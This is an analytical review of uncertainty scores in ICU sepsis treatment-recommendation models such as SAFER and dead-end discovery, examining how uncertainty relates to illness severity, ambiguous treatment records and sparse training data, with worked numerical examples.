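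The two measures can move in opposite directions because entropy depends on how close the average forecast is to certainty of either outcome, while disagreement depends on how far apart the models' forecasts are. In an example with two models and two outcomes, as before, the models put the patient's chance of survival at 75 and 85 percent early in a stay. The average forecast has an entropy of 0.50, and the disagreement score is 0.008. If the patient deteriorates and the models move to 2 and 20 percent, entropy falls to 0.35 but disagreement rises to 0.047. If the patient recovers instead and the models move to 98 and 99 percent, entropy falls to 0.08 and disagreement to 0.001.

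The disagreement score is calculated the same way for death and survival. If the models had put the recovering patient's chances at 80 and 98 percent, the score would again have been 0.047. The asymmetry in the real curves must therefore come from what the models learned. Deaths are rare and varied, and Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that survivors all approach a healthy state before they leave, so the models have many similar cases to learn from.

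The researchers sampled deaths more often during training, which makes this harder to interpret. Each batch of 100 hourly steps contained, on average, one step that ended in death. Extra training on such states should make the models' outputs more similar, but each model trains on its own small set of deaths, which could increase the differences between them.

Nanayakkara and colleagues also show two individual patients. In one who died, the models became less certain when the patient's health started to deteriorate. The other survived but deteriorated about 25 hours after admission, when the SOFA score rose, blood pressure fell and the expected values of the treatments dropped. The values later recovered, and uncertainty stayed much lower than in the patient who died. The researchers did not match the two patients on SOFA, so the difference in uncertainty may only reflect how ill each was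 at their worst. Even if they had been equally ill, two patients would give only a hint that uncertainty reflects more than severity.

Some of the rise in uncertainty in the last hours before death may come from patients whose doctors had already stopped trying to prolong life, and an alarm would not help these patients. In patients who died, clinicians gave vasopressors about 40 percent of the time on average, but this share dropped rapidly in the last ten hours, while the model kept recommending the drugs. Nanayakkara and colleagues note that families often decide, after talking to the doctors, to stop extraordinary measures, and that the training data did not include these decisions.

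### Problems with curves aligned to the outcome

A doctor can't place a current patient on a time axis that counts down to death. For example, 30 hours into a stay, the doctor doesn't know whether the patient will die in 10 hours or be discharged in three days. At 10 hours before death, the curve also averages patients on their first day with patients in their third week. The doctor needs to know how many of all the patients with the same score will deteriorate soon.

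A high uncertainty score can be a poor predictor of imminent death even if the curves look far apart. States close to death are relatively uncommon in the data of Nanayakkara and colleagues. Suppose that 1.7 percent of all hourly steps fell within 24 hours of a death, and that the score were high in 80 percent of those hours and 10 percent of all others. Only 12 percent of high scores would then be followed by death within a day.

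An average curve can also misrepresent how individual patients' scores change. For example, ten patients' scores might each jump once, from 0.1 to 0.5, with the first patient's jump 20 hours before death, the second's 18 hours before, and so on down to 2 hours. The average would climb steadily for most of a day, even though no patient's score rose gradually and half the jumps came 10 hours or less before death. An alarm designed to detect a slow upward trend would be based on a pattern that none of these patients had.

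The average also covers different patients at different points on the curve. The point at 72 hours before death includes only people who spent at least three days in intensive care, while those who died on their first day appear only near the end. If patients who die quickly have high scores from the moment they arrive, the average will rise towards death even if no one's score changes.

Nanayakkara and colleagues also excluded patients who left intensive care and then died in hospital days or weeks later. Their data ended at release, so the researchers could not count them as survivors or as deaths in intensive care. The exclusion is reasonable for training, but it means the curves omit the patients in whom a falling score before release might have been falsely reassuring.

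Patients who die may also differ from survivors from the start, as *RealICU* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026; a different group from SAFER's) found without using an uncertainty score. This benchmark for AI models divides 94 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, balanced by outcome, into half-hour windows. Senior physicians who could see the whole stay labelled the patient's status in 930 windows as improving, stable or deteriorating. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then labelled 11,862 windows, also with access to the whole stay. Its status labels agreed closely with the physicians', with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.987 out of 1.

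*RealICU* plots average patient trajectories by scoring deteriorating as −1, stable as 0 and improving as +1, and rescaling every stay to the same length. At admission, survivors were close to stable on average, and patients who died already scored lower. The gap widened as survivors drifted towards improving, and the average for patients who died fell sharply in the last fifth of the stay. Individual patients varied widely around both averages. Curves based on a simple three-way label of patient status thus separate survivors from patients who died much as the uncertainty curves do.

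Hindsight may have created part of the early gap, because the language model had access to how each stay ended. It may have judged an ambiguous first day more harshly in a patient who later died. Rescaling also makes it impossible to read a lead time from the curves, since the last fifth of a one-day stay is about five hours and the last fifth of a 15-day stay is three days.

*RealICU* also shows how much harder it is to judge a patient's direction in real time. The best system that the researchers tested, also built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, had only the record up to the current window and got the patient's status right in 46 percent of the windows that physicians had labelled. Always answering "stable" would have been right in 63 percent. Newer models may well do better, but a trend that is obvious in a finished record may not be obvious while it is happening.

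### Estimating the danger directly

A more direct way to find patients in danger is to predict their risk of death. *Feature Explanations in Recurrent Neural Networks for Predicting Risk of Mortality* does this with a network that uses the last eight hours of data. On average, the predicted risk fell slightly in survivors until discharge. In patients who died, it was high and kept rising, passing 50 percent 8 hours before death in the eICU database and 4 hours before death in MIMIC. These curves have much the same shape as the disagreement curves, and a probability of death is easier to interpret than a KL divergence.

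SOFA alone is a weak baseline. *DeepSOFA* (2018), which introduced an hourly severity score based on a neural network, describes a 25-year-old woman with cystic fibrosis who died after 112 hours in intensive care. On her second day, she needed more oxygen and her chest pain was worsening, but a model based on SOFA still estimated her risk of death at below 5 percent. In her last five hours, that model's estimate was 51.5 percent and DeepSOFA's was 99.6 percent. An uncertainty score that outperformed SOFA might therefore do no better than a good risk model.

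Risk models can also give early warnings in individual cases. *Dynamic survival prediction in intensive care units from heterogeneous time series* describes a man over 90 who died of heart failure 65 hours after admission. His predicted risk of death was 19.2 percent after one hour and above 50 percent by the third. This is an illustrative case, like the examples from Nanayakkara and colleagues, but the warning came from the predicted risk itself.

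A more ambitious method tries to estimate whether treatment can still save the patient. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues define a dead end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatments follow. They look for dead ends with two networks trained by offline reinforcement learning, without discounting later rewards. The D-network's reward is −1 if the patient dies, the R-network's is +1 if the patient recovers, and both are 0 otherwise.

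The D-network's value for a treatment, Q_D(s, a), lies between −1 and 0. If the network has learned perfectly, −Q_D is the probability of death after giving treatment *a* in state *s*, assuming the best possible care from then on. In a true dead end, Q_D is −1 for every treatment. The R-network's value, Q_R, lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the best achievable chance of recovery. The system takes the median of each value over the 25 possible treatments and raises a red flag if the median Q_D is below −0.25 and the median Q_R is below 0.75. A more sensitive yellow flag uses thresholds of −0.15 and 0.85.

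Fatemi and colleagues studied 19,611 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III, of whom 1,881 died. They divided the records into four-hour steps and tested the method on a fifth of the patients. They estimated that 2.7 percent of the patients who died had entered a dead end up to 48 hours before the end of their record, with a false-positive rate of 0.2 percent among survivors. About a third of the patients who died stayed on a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5 percent of survivors. A record can end hours or days before biological death, for instance when a patient asks for treatment to stop.

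Fatemi and colleagues partly avoided the problem of the unknown end point by aligning patients on the first flag, which a clinician could see when it happened. They compared 77 survivors with 74 patients who died, all with at least 24 hours of data before the flag and 16 hours after it. The groups had similar SOFA scores and value estimates before the flag and diverged after it. They concluded that the groups were not inherently different, and that SOFA is not enough to identify a dead end because most patients already had a high score.

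The similarity before the flag is partly due to how the patients were selected. Everyone in the comparison had estimates that stayed above the cut-offs until the flag and fell below them at that step, regardless of what happened later. SOFA scores also began to diverge at about the time of the flag, so it is hard to say how much the flag adds to SOFA. However, the flag does pick out high-risk patients. About half of these 151 patients died, compared with a tenth of all test patients, although the requirement for 40 hours of data makes them an unusual group.

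The networks in dead-end discovery estimate average outcomes. In *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) introduced DistDeD, a version that estimates the full distribution of possible outcomes instead. They also added a penalty that keeps the networks from overestimating treatments missing from the data. DistDeD judges each treatment by its conditional value at risk, the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α at 0.1, for example, it draws 1,000 samples from the predicted distribution and averages the lowest 100.

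This measure is better suited to an alarm than entropy, because it never improves as death becomes more likely. But it may contain little beyond ordinary risk. In the D-network's task, the outcome is either −1 or 0. If the network has learned the true probability of death *p*, the conditional value at risk is

−p/α if p is less than α, and −1 otherwise

Killian and colleagues used a cut-off of −0.5 in one comparison. With that cut-off, setting α to 0.05 flags every patient whose risk of death is at least 2.5 percent, and setting it to 0.5 flags every patient whose risk is at least 25 percent. In this ideal case, choosing α amounts to choosing a threshold for the risk of death.

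Killian and colleagues tested DistDeD on MIMIC-IV, with hourly steps and 6,188 patients, of whom 836 died. They report that, compared with the original dead-end method, it warned of risk 10 hours earlier on average and increased detection by 20 percent. Neither figure shows that it was ahead of clinicians or SOFA. The 20 percent is a relative increase in the area under the curve (AUC), from 0.66 to 0.79. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died has a worse score than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Most of the increase did not require the outcome distributions, since the AUC was already 0.77 with the penalty alone.

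The researchers also counted how many of the held-back patients received a flag at any time during their stay. From their percentages, one can work out how many of the flagged patients died:

| Method | Patients who died: share flagged | Survivors: share flagged | Share of flagged patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dead-end discovery | 41% | 11% | 37% |
| DistDeD, α = 1 | 58% | 16% | 36% |
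| DistDeD, α = 0.5 | 77% | 34% | 26% |
| DistDeD, α = 0.05 | 95% | 80% | 16% |

At the most cautious setting, DistDeD flagged nearly everyone who died, but it also flagged four out of five survivors, so a flagged patient was hardly more likely to die than the average patient in the test set, where 13.5 percent died. Killian and colleagues found that DistDeD raised its flags earlier than the original method by a similar margin in survivors and in patients who died, so at least some of the 10-hour gain in lead time probably comes from flagging more readily. Still, with α at 1, which uses the ordinary average, DistDeD caught 58 percent of the patients who died, compared with 41 percent for the original method, and about the same share of flagged patients died under both methods. DistDeD therefore estimates risk better than the original method, and an uncertainty score would have to add something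 to an estimate at least this good.

### Separating uncertainty from severity

Neither SAFER nor Nanayakkara and colleagues report such a comparison. Both models take SOFA as an input, and Nanayakkara and colleagues' model also uses changes in SOFA in its reward, so either uncertainty score could follow severity closely.

An uncertainty score can appear to predict death without adding any information beyond severity of illness. Suppose 1,000 patients are mildly ill, with a 5 percent risk of death, and 1,000 are severely ill, with a 50 percent risk. The model is uncertain about 20 percent of the mild cases and 80 percent of the severe ones, but within each group, uncertain and certain cases die equally often. Overall, 41 percent of the patients with high uncertainty die, compared with 14 percent of those with low uncertainty. A doctor who already knew which patients were severely ill would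 learn nothing more about their risk of death from the score.

To find out whether this is what happens in real patients, one could calculate the following at each hour, in patients whose data the models had not trained on:

logit P(Y = 1) = a + b · SOFA + c · ΔSOFA + d · logit(r) + e · u

Here Y is 1 if the patient deteriorates within the next 24 hours, ΔSOFA is the recent change in SOFA, r is the risk of death predicted by a good model, and u is the uncertainty score or its recent rise. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and a to e are constants estimated from the data. If e is close to zero, and predictions are no better with u than without it, uncertainty adds no predictive information beyond severity. Since hours from the same patient are not independent, the margins of error would have to reflect the number of patients, which is much smaller than the number of hours.

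The data and methods needed for this test already exist. Barboi, Tzavelis and Muhammad (2022), in *Comparison of Severity of Illness Scores and Artificial Intelligence Models*, note that developers of models that predict death in intensive care use severity scores as a reference point. *TrajSurv* (2025) calculates SOFA every hour from two public databases and measures its trend over four-hour intervals. The outcome could combine deaths with the measure used in *Predicting Future Organ Dysfunction in ICU Patients Using Temporal Convolutional Networks* (2026), a rise in SOFA of at least 2 points within 24 hours. That paper's model predicted such rises with an AUC of only 0.66 and failed to anticipate abrupt changes, so an additional signal could be useful.

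A positive result would still need checking, because it could come from poor calibration in the risk model. According to *Developing well-calibrated illness severity scores for decision support in the critically ill*, severity models tend to be most poorly calibrated in the sickest patients. Suppose the risk model predicts a 40 percent chance of death for patients of whom 60 percent die, and uncertainty happens to be high in those patients. Adding the uncertainty score would then improve the prediction by correcting the risk model's error, and e would be positive. Recalibrating the risk model might improve the prediction just as much, so a researcher should do that before adding the uncertainty score.

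Uncertainty may have uses other than predicting deterioration. A model might be sure how to treat a very ill patient and unsure how to treat a mildly ill one with a transplanted heart. A high uncertainty score should then mean that the recommendation is more likely to be wrong, whether or not the patient is in danger. Some evidence suggests that uncertainty and error go together in predictions of outcomes. In *Paying attention to cardiac surgical risk*, the best models predicted 30-day mortality in MIMIC-III with an AUC of 0.78, which rose to 0.82 among high-confidence cases. *Uncertainty-aware deep learning for trustworthy prediction of long-term outcome after endovascular thrombectomy*, a study of patients who had a blood clot removed, reports an average uncertainty of 0.32 for correctly classified patients and 0.57 for misclassified ones.

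Part of such a difference can arise automatically. If a well-calibrated model classifies patients with a 5 percent predicted risk of death as survivors, it will be wrong 5 percent of the time, and at a predicted risk of 50 percent it will be wrong half the time. Any score that is highest near 50 percent, as entropy is, will therefore be higher on average in misclassified patients, even if it adds no information beyond the predicted risk. A fair test would compare patients with the same predicted risk and check whether the model is wrong more often when its uncertainty is high. *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* says that methods for measuring the reliability of predictions for individual patients are still poorly established.

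Errors in treatment recommendations are harder to identify because nobody knows for certain what the right dose was, and the clinician's choice is an imperfect standard. When the *RealICU* physicians reviewed 2,196 recorded actions with hindsight, they rated 72 percent as best practice, 22 percent as acceptable and 5 percent as potentially harmful. They also listed actions to avoid in each window. A researcher could run a treatment-recommendation model on the same patients and check whether, at the same SOFA score and predicted risk, its uncertain recommendations match these harmful actions more often than its confident ones do. With 930 windows from 94 patients, the test could detect only a large difference.

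## When the treatment history is ambiguous

Shen and colleagues propose two causes for the rise in SAFER's uncertainty score, κ, among patients who died. The first is that the training data contain few patients who deteriorated in a similar way. The second is that clinicians may have to improvise when a patient declines quickly, so the record no longer shows what the right treatment was. Shen and colleagues tested neither explanation. More patient records could fix a shortage of similar cases but might do nothing about ambiguous treatment.

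### Why the right dose is unknown

Suppose two patients have the same entries in their records, including a mean arterial pressure of 60 mmHg, a lactate of 4 mmol/L and a SOFA score of 11. The first patient's doctor gives a litre of fluid, and the patient survives. The second patient's doctor gives no fluid and doubles the norepinephrine, and the patient dies. A model that learns to predict the next treatment can't tell these patients apart, so its error is lowest if it gives each treatment a probability of 0.5. A module trained only on survivors might give fluid 0.9 and norepinephrine 0.1. κ is then

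0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 ≈ 0.51

which is above every cut-off that Shen and colleagues tried.

The second patient's death has several possible explanations. An ultrasound may have shown a failing heart, in which case norepinephrine was the right choice but couldn't save her. The doctor may have misjudged the case, and fluid would have saved her. Or she may have refused dialysis, and the doctor held back fluid that her kidneys could not clear. κ is 0.51 in all three cases.

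Mistakes seem to explain only a minority of sepsis deaths. *Prevalence, Underlying Causes, and Preventability of Sepsis-Associated Mortality* is based on clinicians' review of the records of 568 patients who died in six American hospitals or left them for hospice care, 300 of whom had sepsis. According to *Patient characteristics in sepsis-related deaths*, a Norwegian study, these reviewers considered 12 percent of the sepsis-related deaths possibly or definitely preventable with the best hospital care. The share may be higher elsewhere, because these hospitals followed sepsis guidelines unusually closely. The reviewers looked for errors such as late antibiotics, which a different dose of fluid or vasopressor would not have corrected. For most of these patients, death is therefore weak evidence that the doses were wrong.

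Even without mistakes, clinicians treat difficult cases in many different ways. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave critical-care physicians written cases of complex sepsis, each with 14 to 16 possible treatments. Without AI advice, the physicians chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case. A panel of five experts had rated only 47 percent of their choices as optimal. If these had been real patients, the recorded treatment would have depended heavily on which physician was on duty.

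The same researchers tested a recommendation model on the records of 6,928 patients. Its policy scored higher overall than the clinicians' under weighted importance sampling, but the advantage disappeared in patients whose viable treatments varied widely. The researchers found no such drop in patients with high SOFA scores, although the margin of error was wide. Off-policy estimates are weak evidence, but these suggest that ambiguity about treatment differs from severity of illness, so a score that actually measured ambiguity could add information to SOFA.

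### Limits on care that the data omit

A recorded dose may also reflect a decision to limit care. For example, a patient may have accepted antibiotics and fluid but refused vasopressors. In 21 intensive care units in Singapore, clinicians withheld vasopressors or similar drugs from 1.8 percent of 8,907 patients and withdrew them from 1.8 percent, according to *Predictors and outcomes of withholding and withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*.

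Limits on treatment are uncommon among all patients but very common among those who die. *End-of-life practices in 11 German intensive care units* reports 816 hospital deaths in patients with a limit and 125 in patients without one, so 87 percent of the deaths involved a limit. These patients' treatment histories are supposed to explain the rise in uncertainty.

Practice also varies between hospitals. Nyambod, Wagoh and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment Limitation and Risk-Adjusted Mortality Benchmarking in 190 Intensive Care Units*, studied 136,236 American admissions. Clinicians documented a treatment limit within the first 24 hours in 9.9 percent of admissions, and these accounted for a third of all deaths. The fifth of units with the highest rate of documented limits had 2.9 times the rate of the lowest fifth, even after the researchers balanced the groups for measured differences between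 patients.

Nyambod and colleagues also checked a standard severity model, APACHE IVa, which has no input for limits on care. Patients receiving only comfort care died 1.87 times as often as the model predicted, while patients receiving full treatment died 0.62 times as often. A treatment-recommendation model without this input has a similar problem. Two patients with the same measurements can receive different doses and have different outcomes because of a decision to limit care that is missing from the data.

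SAFER's structured inputs do not include limits on care. Its clinical notes may mention them, but Shen and colleagues don't report whether the network uses those mentions. Researchers could add the information where it exists. eICU, the database Nyambod and colleagues used, records limits on care and the time of each entry.

### How SAFER gives uncertain cases less weight

Although Shen and colleagues trust only survivors' treatment labels, discarding everyone who died would waste information. They therefore keep these patients and fine-tune the all-patients module with a loss function that gives uncertain cases less weight:

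L = (1/N) · Σ [ −(1 − κ̂ᵢ) · ln p_all(yᵢ|hᵢ) + γ · κᵢ² ]

The sum runs over the N training cases, yᵢ is the treatment clinicians gave in case *i*, κ̂ᵢ is a normalized version of κᵢ, and γ sets the strength of the last term. If the module gives the recorded treatment a probability of 0.3, the ordinary loss is −ln 0.3, or 1.20. The case contributes 1.08 to the first term if κ̂ᵢ is 0.1 but only 0.24 if κ̂ᵢ is 0.8, so in the second case training pushes the module much less toward that treatment.

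The formula does not include whether the patient died, so a survivor in a state with a high κ also loses weight, and a patient who died in a state with a low κ counts almost fully. The weight therefore reflects how the two modules differ in that state and is not evidence about whether this patient's treatment was right.

The last term penalizes a large gap between the modules. This conflicts somewhat with using κ as a warning, because training reduces the gap that is supposed to alert the clinician. Shen and colleagues found that performance was worse when γ was too small or too large.

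They then compared the full model with versions without some of its parts. The table gives the macro-AUC, which measures how well a model distinguishes the steps at which clinicians gave a particular treatment from all other steps, averaged over the treatments. It counts rare treatments as much as common ones, which is useful here because one treatment class makes up 61 percent of the labels.

| Version of SAFER | Macro-AUC, MIMIC-III | Macro-AUC, MIMIC-IV | Estimated mortality reduction, MIMIC-III | Estimated mortality reduction, MIMIC-IV |
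|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, no fine-tuning | 0.714 | 0.685 | 0.240 | 0.232 |
| Survivors only | 0.824 | 0.832 | 0.298 | 0.377 |
| Full model | 0.867 | 0.876 | 0.389 | 0.456 |

The full model has the best results, but leaving out the patients who died achieves about three-quarters of its improvement in macro-AUC. Keeping them at a lower weight accounts for the rest. Shen and colleagues did not test giving every patient who died the same reduced weight, so it is unclear whether κ discounts the right cases.

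They also measured accuracy only on survivors, because they consider only those labels fully reliable. Giving less weight to patients who died is likely to raise accuracy on this test, since the model then trains more on survivors. The accuracy results therefore provide no evidence about the recommendations for patients who died, the group in which uncertainty rose.

### Where the mortality reduction comes from

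The mortality figures are estimates from a second neural network, which Shen and colleagues trained to predict death from patients' data and recorded treatments. They then replaced the recorded treatments with SAFER's recommendations and compared the predicted mortality with the observed mortality.

They describe the reduction as the difference between the two rates. But only 12 percent of the MIMIC-III patients died, so a reduction of 0.389 can't be a difference of 38.9 percentage points. If it is a relative reduction, mortality would fall from 12.0 to 7.4 percent in MIMIC-III and from 16.3 to 8.9 percent in MIMIC-IV.

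Even on that reading, the comparison is uneven, because it compares SAFER's predicted mortality with the clinicians' observed mortality. If the second network generally predicts too few deaths, every recommendation model will seem to save lives. The version without fine-tuning gives some reason to suspect this. Shen and colleagues trained it only to predict what clinicians would do next, yet its estimated reduction in mortality was 0.24 in one database and 0.23 in the other. Always choosing the most common treatment might avoid some deaths from unusual decisions, but a reduction of almost a quarter seems large for a model that imitates clinicians.

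The estimate, like off-policy evaluation, can also be wrong if something unrecorded affected both treatment and death. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) gives the example that sicker patients receive more fluid and vasopressors and also die more often, which can make lower doses look safer than they are. An outcome model with this error would overstate SAFER's benefit whenever SAFER recommended less treatment than clinicians gave.

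### Whether survival shows that the treatment was right

Park, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating and Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Truncation by Death*, divide patients into types according to whether they would survive under each course of treatment. Some patients would survive under any treatment, some would die under any treatment, and the rest would survive under some treatments but not others. Nobody can observe a patient's type directly, because each patient receives only one course of treatment.

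Suppose that of 100 patients, 80 would survive with either treatment A or treatment B, 10 would die with either, 6 would survive only with A, and 4 only with B. Doctors give A to half the patients of each type and B to the other half. Then 85 patients survive, but only five of them owe their survival to the choice of treatment. Among the survivors, 43 had A and 42 had B. A is the better treatment, since 86 patients would survive if everyone received it, compared with 84 if everyone received B. But a model trained on survivors would learn to give the two treatments almost equal probabilities.

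Clinical trials also suggest that different treatments can lead to similar survival. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, a review published in September 2026, covers two large randomized trials of starting vasopressors before patients had received all their initial fluid. Patients who started early reached their blood-pressure target sooner and needed less fluid, but did not survive more often. A survivor's record could therefore contain either strategy, and survival alone would not show which was better for that patient. The review suggests that early vasopressors may still benefit some patients, especially those with very low diastolic pressure, and an average over all patients could hide that benefit.

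Effective treatments are more common among survivors than among patients overall, but only slightly if most patients would have survived anyway. A single patient's survival is weak evidence that the doses were right. According to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to AI advice on sepsis, the complexity of the disease makes the effect of treatment on individual outcomes "largely unknowable".

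### Expert judgement after cardiac arrest

Research on cardiac arrest offers another way to handle missing labels. Many patients remain in a coma after resuscitation. If doctors expect no recovery and withdraw life support, the patient dies, and nobody finds out whether the patient would have recovered. Schoeffer and colleagues introduced the term "label indeterminacy" for this problem in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025).

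In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked 38 experts to review the cases of 1,431 patients who had died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Several experts independently estimated each patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued. In 64 percent of cases, at least one expert put the chance at 1 percent or more. In 48 percent, the experts disagreed about whether it reached 1 percent. The experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic.

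Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), a different group from SAFER's, used these judgements to train and test prediction models in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*. Their cohort had 1,068 patients with known outcomes and 1,429 whose outcomes had become unobservable. They trained one model only on the known outcomes. They trained another to also match the experts' average estimate for the remaining patients, and gave extra weight to known poor outcomes.

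The two models ranked the patients with known outcomes almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.882 and 0.884. But for patients whose outcomes were unobservable, the first model's predictions differed from the experts' estimates by 41 percentage points on average, and the second model's by only 5. The second model came closer partly because it predicted a low chance of recovery for almost everyone, including patients who did recover. Its mean squared error on known outcomes was 0.407, compared with 0.116 for the first model and 0.25 for predicting a 50 percent chance for every patient.

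SAFER's accuracy results might not show similar differences, because two versions could predict survivors' treatments equally well and still make very different recommendations for patients who are dying. Experts could judge which doses were reasonable for these patients, but researchers would have to choose a sample. Elmer and colleagues' experts spent about 14 minutes on each estimate. At that pace, getting three opinions on every time step of the 3,786 patients who died in SAFER's MIMIC-IV data would take roughly 31,000 hours. The experts would probably still disagree on some cases. Shen, Huang and colleagues point out that experts may disagree because the answer is uncertain, even if none of them has made a mistake.

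### When a model depends on earlier doses

An erratic treatment history can also affect a recommendation directly if the model uses past doses as inputs. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* includes the fluid and vasopressors given in the previous 12 hours in its model, because two patients with identical measurements may be in very different condition if only one has had treatment.

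But a model can come to depend too heavily on this information. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, studied a policy for a simulated intensive care unit based on about 17,000 MIMIC-III patients. The simulation has only 716 patient states, each described by 47 numbers, so COOL-MC, a tool for checking learned policies, can calculate the exact probability of survival under any policy. Gross trained a neural network to imitate the best policy for the simulation and then improved it with reinforcement learning. Under the resulting policy, 87.5 percent of simulated patients survived, the highest share that any policy could achieve.

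Gross then scrambled the values of one input at a time and measured how much the policy's choices changed. The fluid dose from the previous four hours was the most important input in 93.4 percent of states. Removing it from the network also reduced survival more than removing any other input. Gross concludes that the policy relied almost entirely on past doses and might fail outside the simulation. The ranking shows that the fluid dose mattered most, but not that the other 46 inputs hardly mattered. The network learned from the best policy for a simulation, not from clinicians' decisions, so other sepsis models may behave differently.

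If a model depends this heavily on the last dose, irregular treatment could make its advice unstable. Suppose a patient receives 0, 1,000, 0 and 750 ml of fluid in four successive windows because doctors on different shifts disagree. The model might recommend a lot of fluid in one window and none in the next, although the patient has barely changed. Its uncertainty score could also jump, or it could stay low because the model continues from the last dose with high confidence. Researchers could check for this by keeping the patient's measurements the same, substituting a steady series of doses, and recalculating the recommendation and the score.

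This is unlikely to explain the rise in κ, because SAFER's structured inputs do not list earlier doses. However, some of the apparent ambiguity in SAFER's data could come from leaving out earlier fluid doses. The SOFA score gives SAFER some indirect information about vasopressors, because its points for circulation depend partly on the dose, but it does not count fluid. Unless the notes mention it, SAFER can't distinguish a patient who has had five litres of fluid from one with the same measurements who has had none, and clinicians would probably treat these patients differently.

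### Why more records may not help

More records would help most if different doses led to visibly different results. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent are Clinicians?*, looked for such differences in 33,779 patients from MIMIC-IV and eICU. They trained 81 models to predict how the severity of illness would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours. The predictions were about equally accurate whether or not the models had learned from the doses, and shuffling the doses made little difference. Yet clinicians did not always give the same doses to patients in the same state, since separate models predicted their doses poorly, especially for fluid. The researchers acknowledge that their models may have failed to use the doses well.

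If doses within the range clinicians use have little effect on survival, they should add little to κ. A high κ would then more likely come from a lack of similar cases or from something unrecorded, such as a limit on care that affects both the dose and the chance of survival.

More records of the same kind would not remove an unrecorded cause of ambiguity. Suppose a database has 20 records of a certain patient state, and clinicians gave fluid in half and norepinephrine in the other half. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share given fluid runs from about 28 to 72 percent. With 2,000 records and the same habits, it narrows to about 48 to 52 percent. The extra records show more clearly that clinicians are divided, but not which of them are right. Recording limits on care or ultrasound results could help explain the division, and a randomized trial could compare the treatments directly.

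For a clinician, a high κ caused by ambiguous treatment means that past practice is a poor guide to the next dose. It doesn't show whether the current treatment is wrong or which alternative is better. The useful response is to look for information the model lacks. If the second patient described at the start of this section has a failing heart or has refused dialysis, knowing this may settle her doctor's choice of treatment, even though κ remains at 0.51.

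## When the training data contain few similar patients

Shen and colleagues propose a lack of precedents as the other cause of the rise in κ. Only 427 of the 3,545 patients in SAFER's MIMIC-III cohort died, and they died in different ways, so a model has few examples of any particular decline. This is a problem of training coverage, meaning how many similar patient states and treatments the training data contain. If poor coverage explains a high score, the model has little basis for its recommendation, and records from more patients with similar states and treatments could help. Studies of intensive-care data suggest that uncertainty tends to be higher in rare states, but it can also stay low for patients very unlike any in the training data.

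### How quickly similar cases run out

At any one time step, the 427 patients who died contribute at most 427 records. Suppose they divide evenly among five kinds of decline, such as heart failure or liver failure. Each group would have about 85 patients, which, if spread evenly over the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, would give three or four examples of each treatment. But one treatment class makes up 61 percent of SAFER's labels, so the real spread is less even, and many treatments would have no examples.

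Close matches become rarer as the number of measurements grows. A dataset of 3,545 patients with 18 four-hour steps each would supply about 64,000 records. If every measurement could only be low, normal or high, ten measurements would allow 59,049 combinations, or about one record for each. SAFER uses 44 measurements that change over time, which would allow about 10²¹ combinations. Real patients fall into a tiny fraction of these, because measurements are correlated. A network also learns patterns that carry over between patients, so it doesn't need an exact match. But it learns those patterns mostly from common cases, and they may not hold in unusual ones.

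Treatment history makes similar patients even rarer, because 25 treatments allow 15,625 possible sequences over three time steps and about 10²⁵ over 18. The nine treatments that Nanayakkara and colleagues used allow only 729 sequences over three steps. They are less detailed, since the lower fluid level covers everything up to 500 ml in an hour, but Nanayakkara and colleagues argue that small differences in dose matter little over such a short time.

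### Evidence that uncertainty is higher in rare states

Nanayakkara and colleagues checked whether their 25 models disagreed more about rare patient states. They estimated how common each state was by fitting a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped distributions, to the data. They averaged the disagreement over all nine treatments for the rarest few percent of states, then repeated this with increasingly large shares of the data. Disagreement was highest among the rarest states and fell as more common states were included.

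This fits the coverage explanation, but the rarest states probably include many that are close to death. The analysis doesn't compare rare and common states at the same SOFA score, so it can't separate the effect of rarity from that of severity. Another result suggests that disagreement depends on more than the number of examples. Even in patients who died, clinicians gave vasopressors only about 40 percent of the time, so the six treatments with a vasopressor shared fewer records than the three without one. The models still disagreed less, on average, about the treatments with a vasopressor.

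An experiment that deliberately changed the coverage provides stronger evidence. Festor, Luise and colleagues (2021), in *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition*, trained a program to cross a simulated grid of seven by seven squares. They kept only 1 percent of the program's moves from the central square in its training data. Epistemic uncertainty became high in that square, while aleatoric uncertainty stayed low across the grid, where nothing happened by chance. In a second grid, wind pushed the program toward a cliff 20 percent of the time, and aleatoric uncertainty was highest where the wind could do the most damage.

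Their method predicts several quantiles of the total reward, from pessimistic to optimistic, and does so with many versions of the network's parameters. If y(i, θ) is quantile *i* as predicted by version θ, the two uncertainties are

epistemic = average over *i* of [ variance over θ of y(i, θ) ]

aleatoric = variance over *i* of [ average over θ of y(i, θ) ]

Suppose one version predicts −10 for a bad outcome and 10 for a good one, and another predicts −6 and 14. At each quantile the versions are 4 apart, which gives an epistemic variance of 4. The average predictions are −8 and 12, which gives an aleatoric variance of 100. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the patient's prospects rather than the model.

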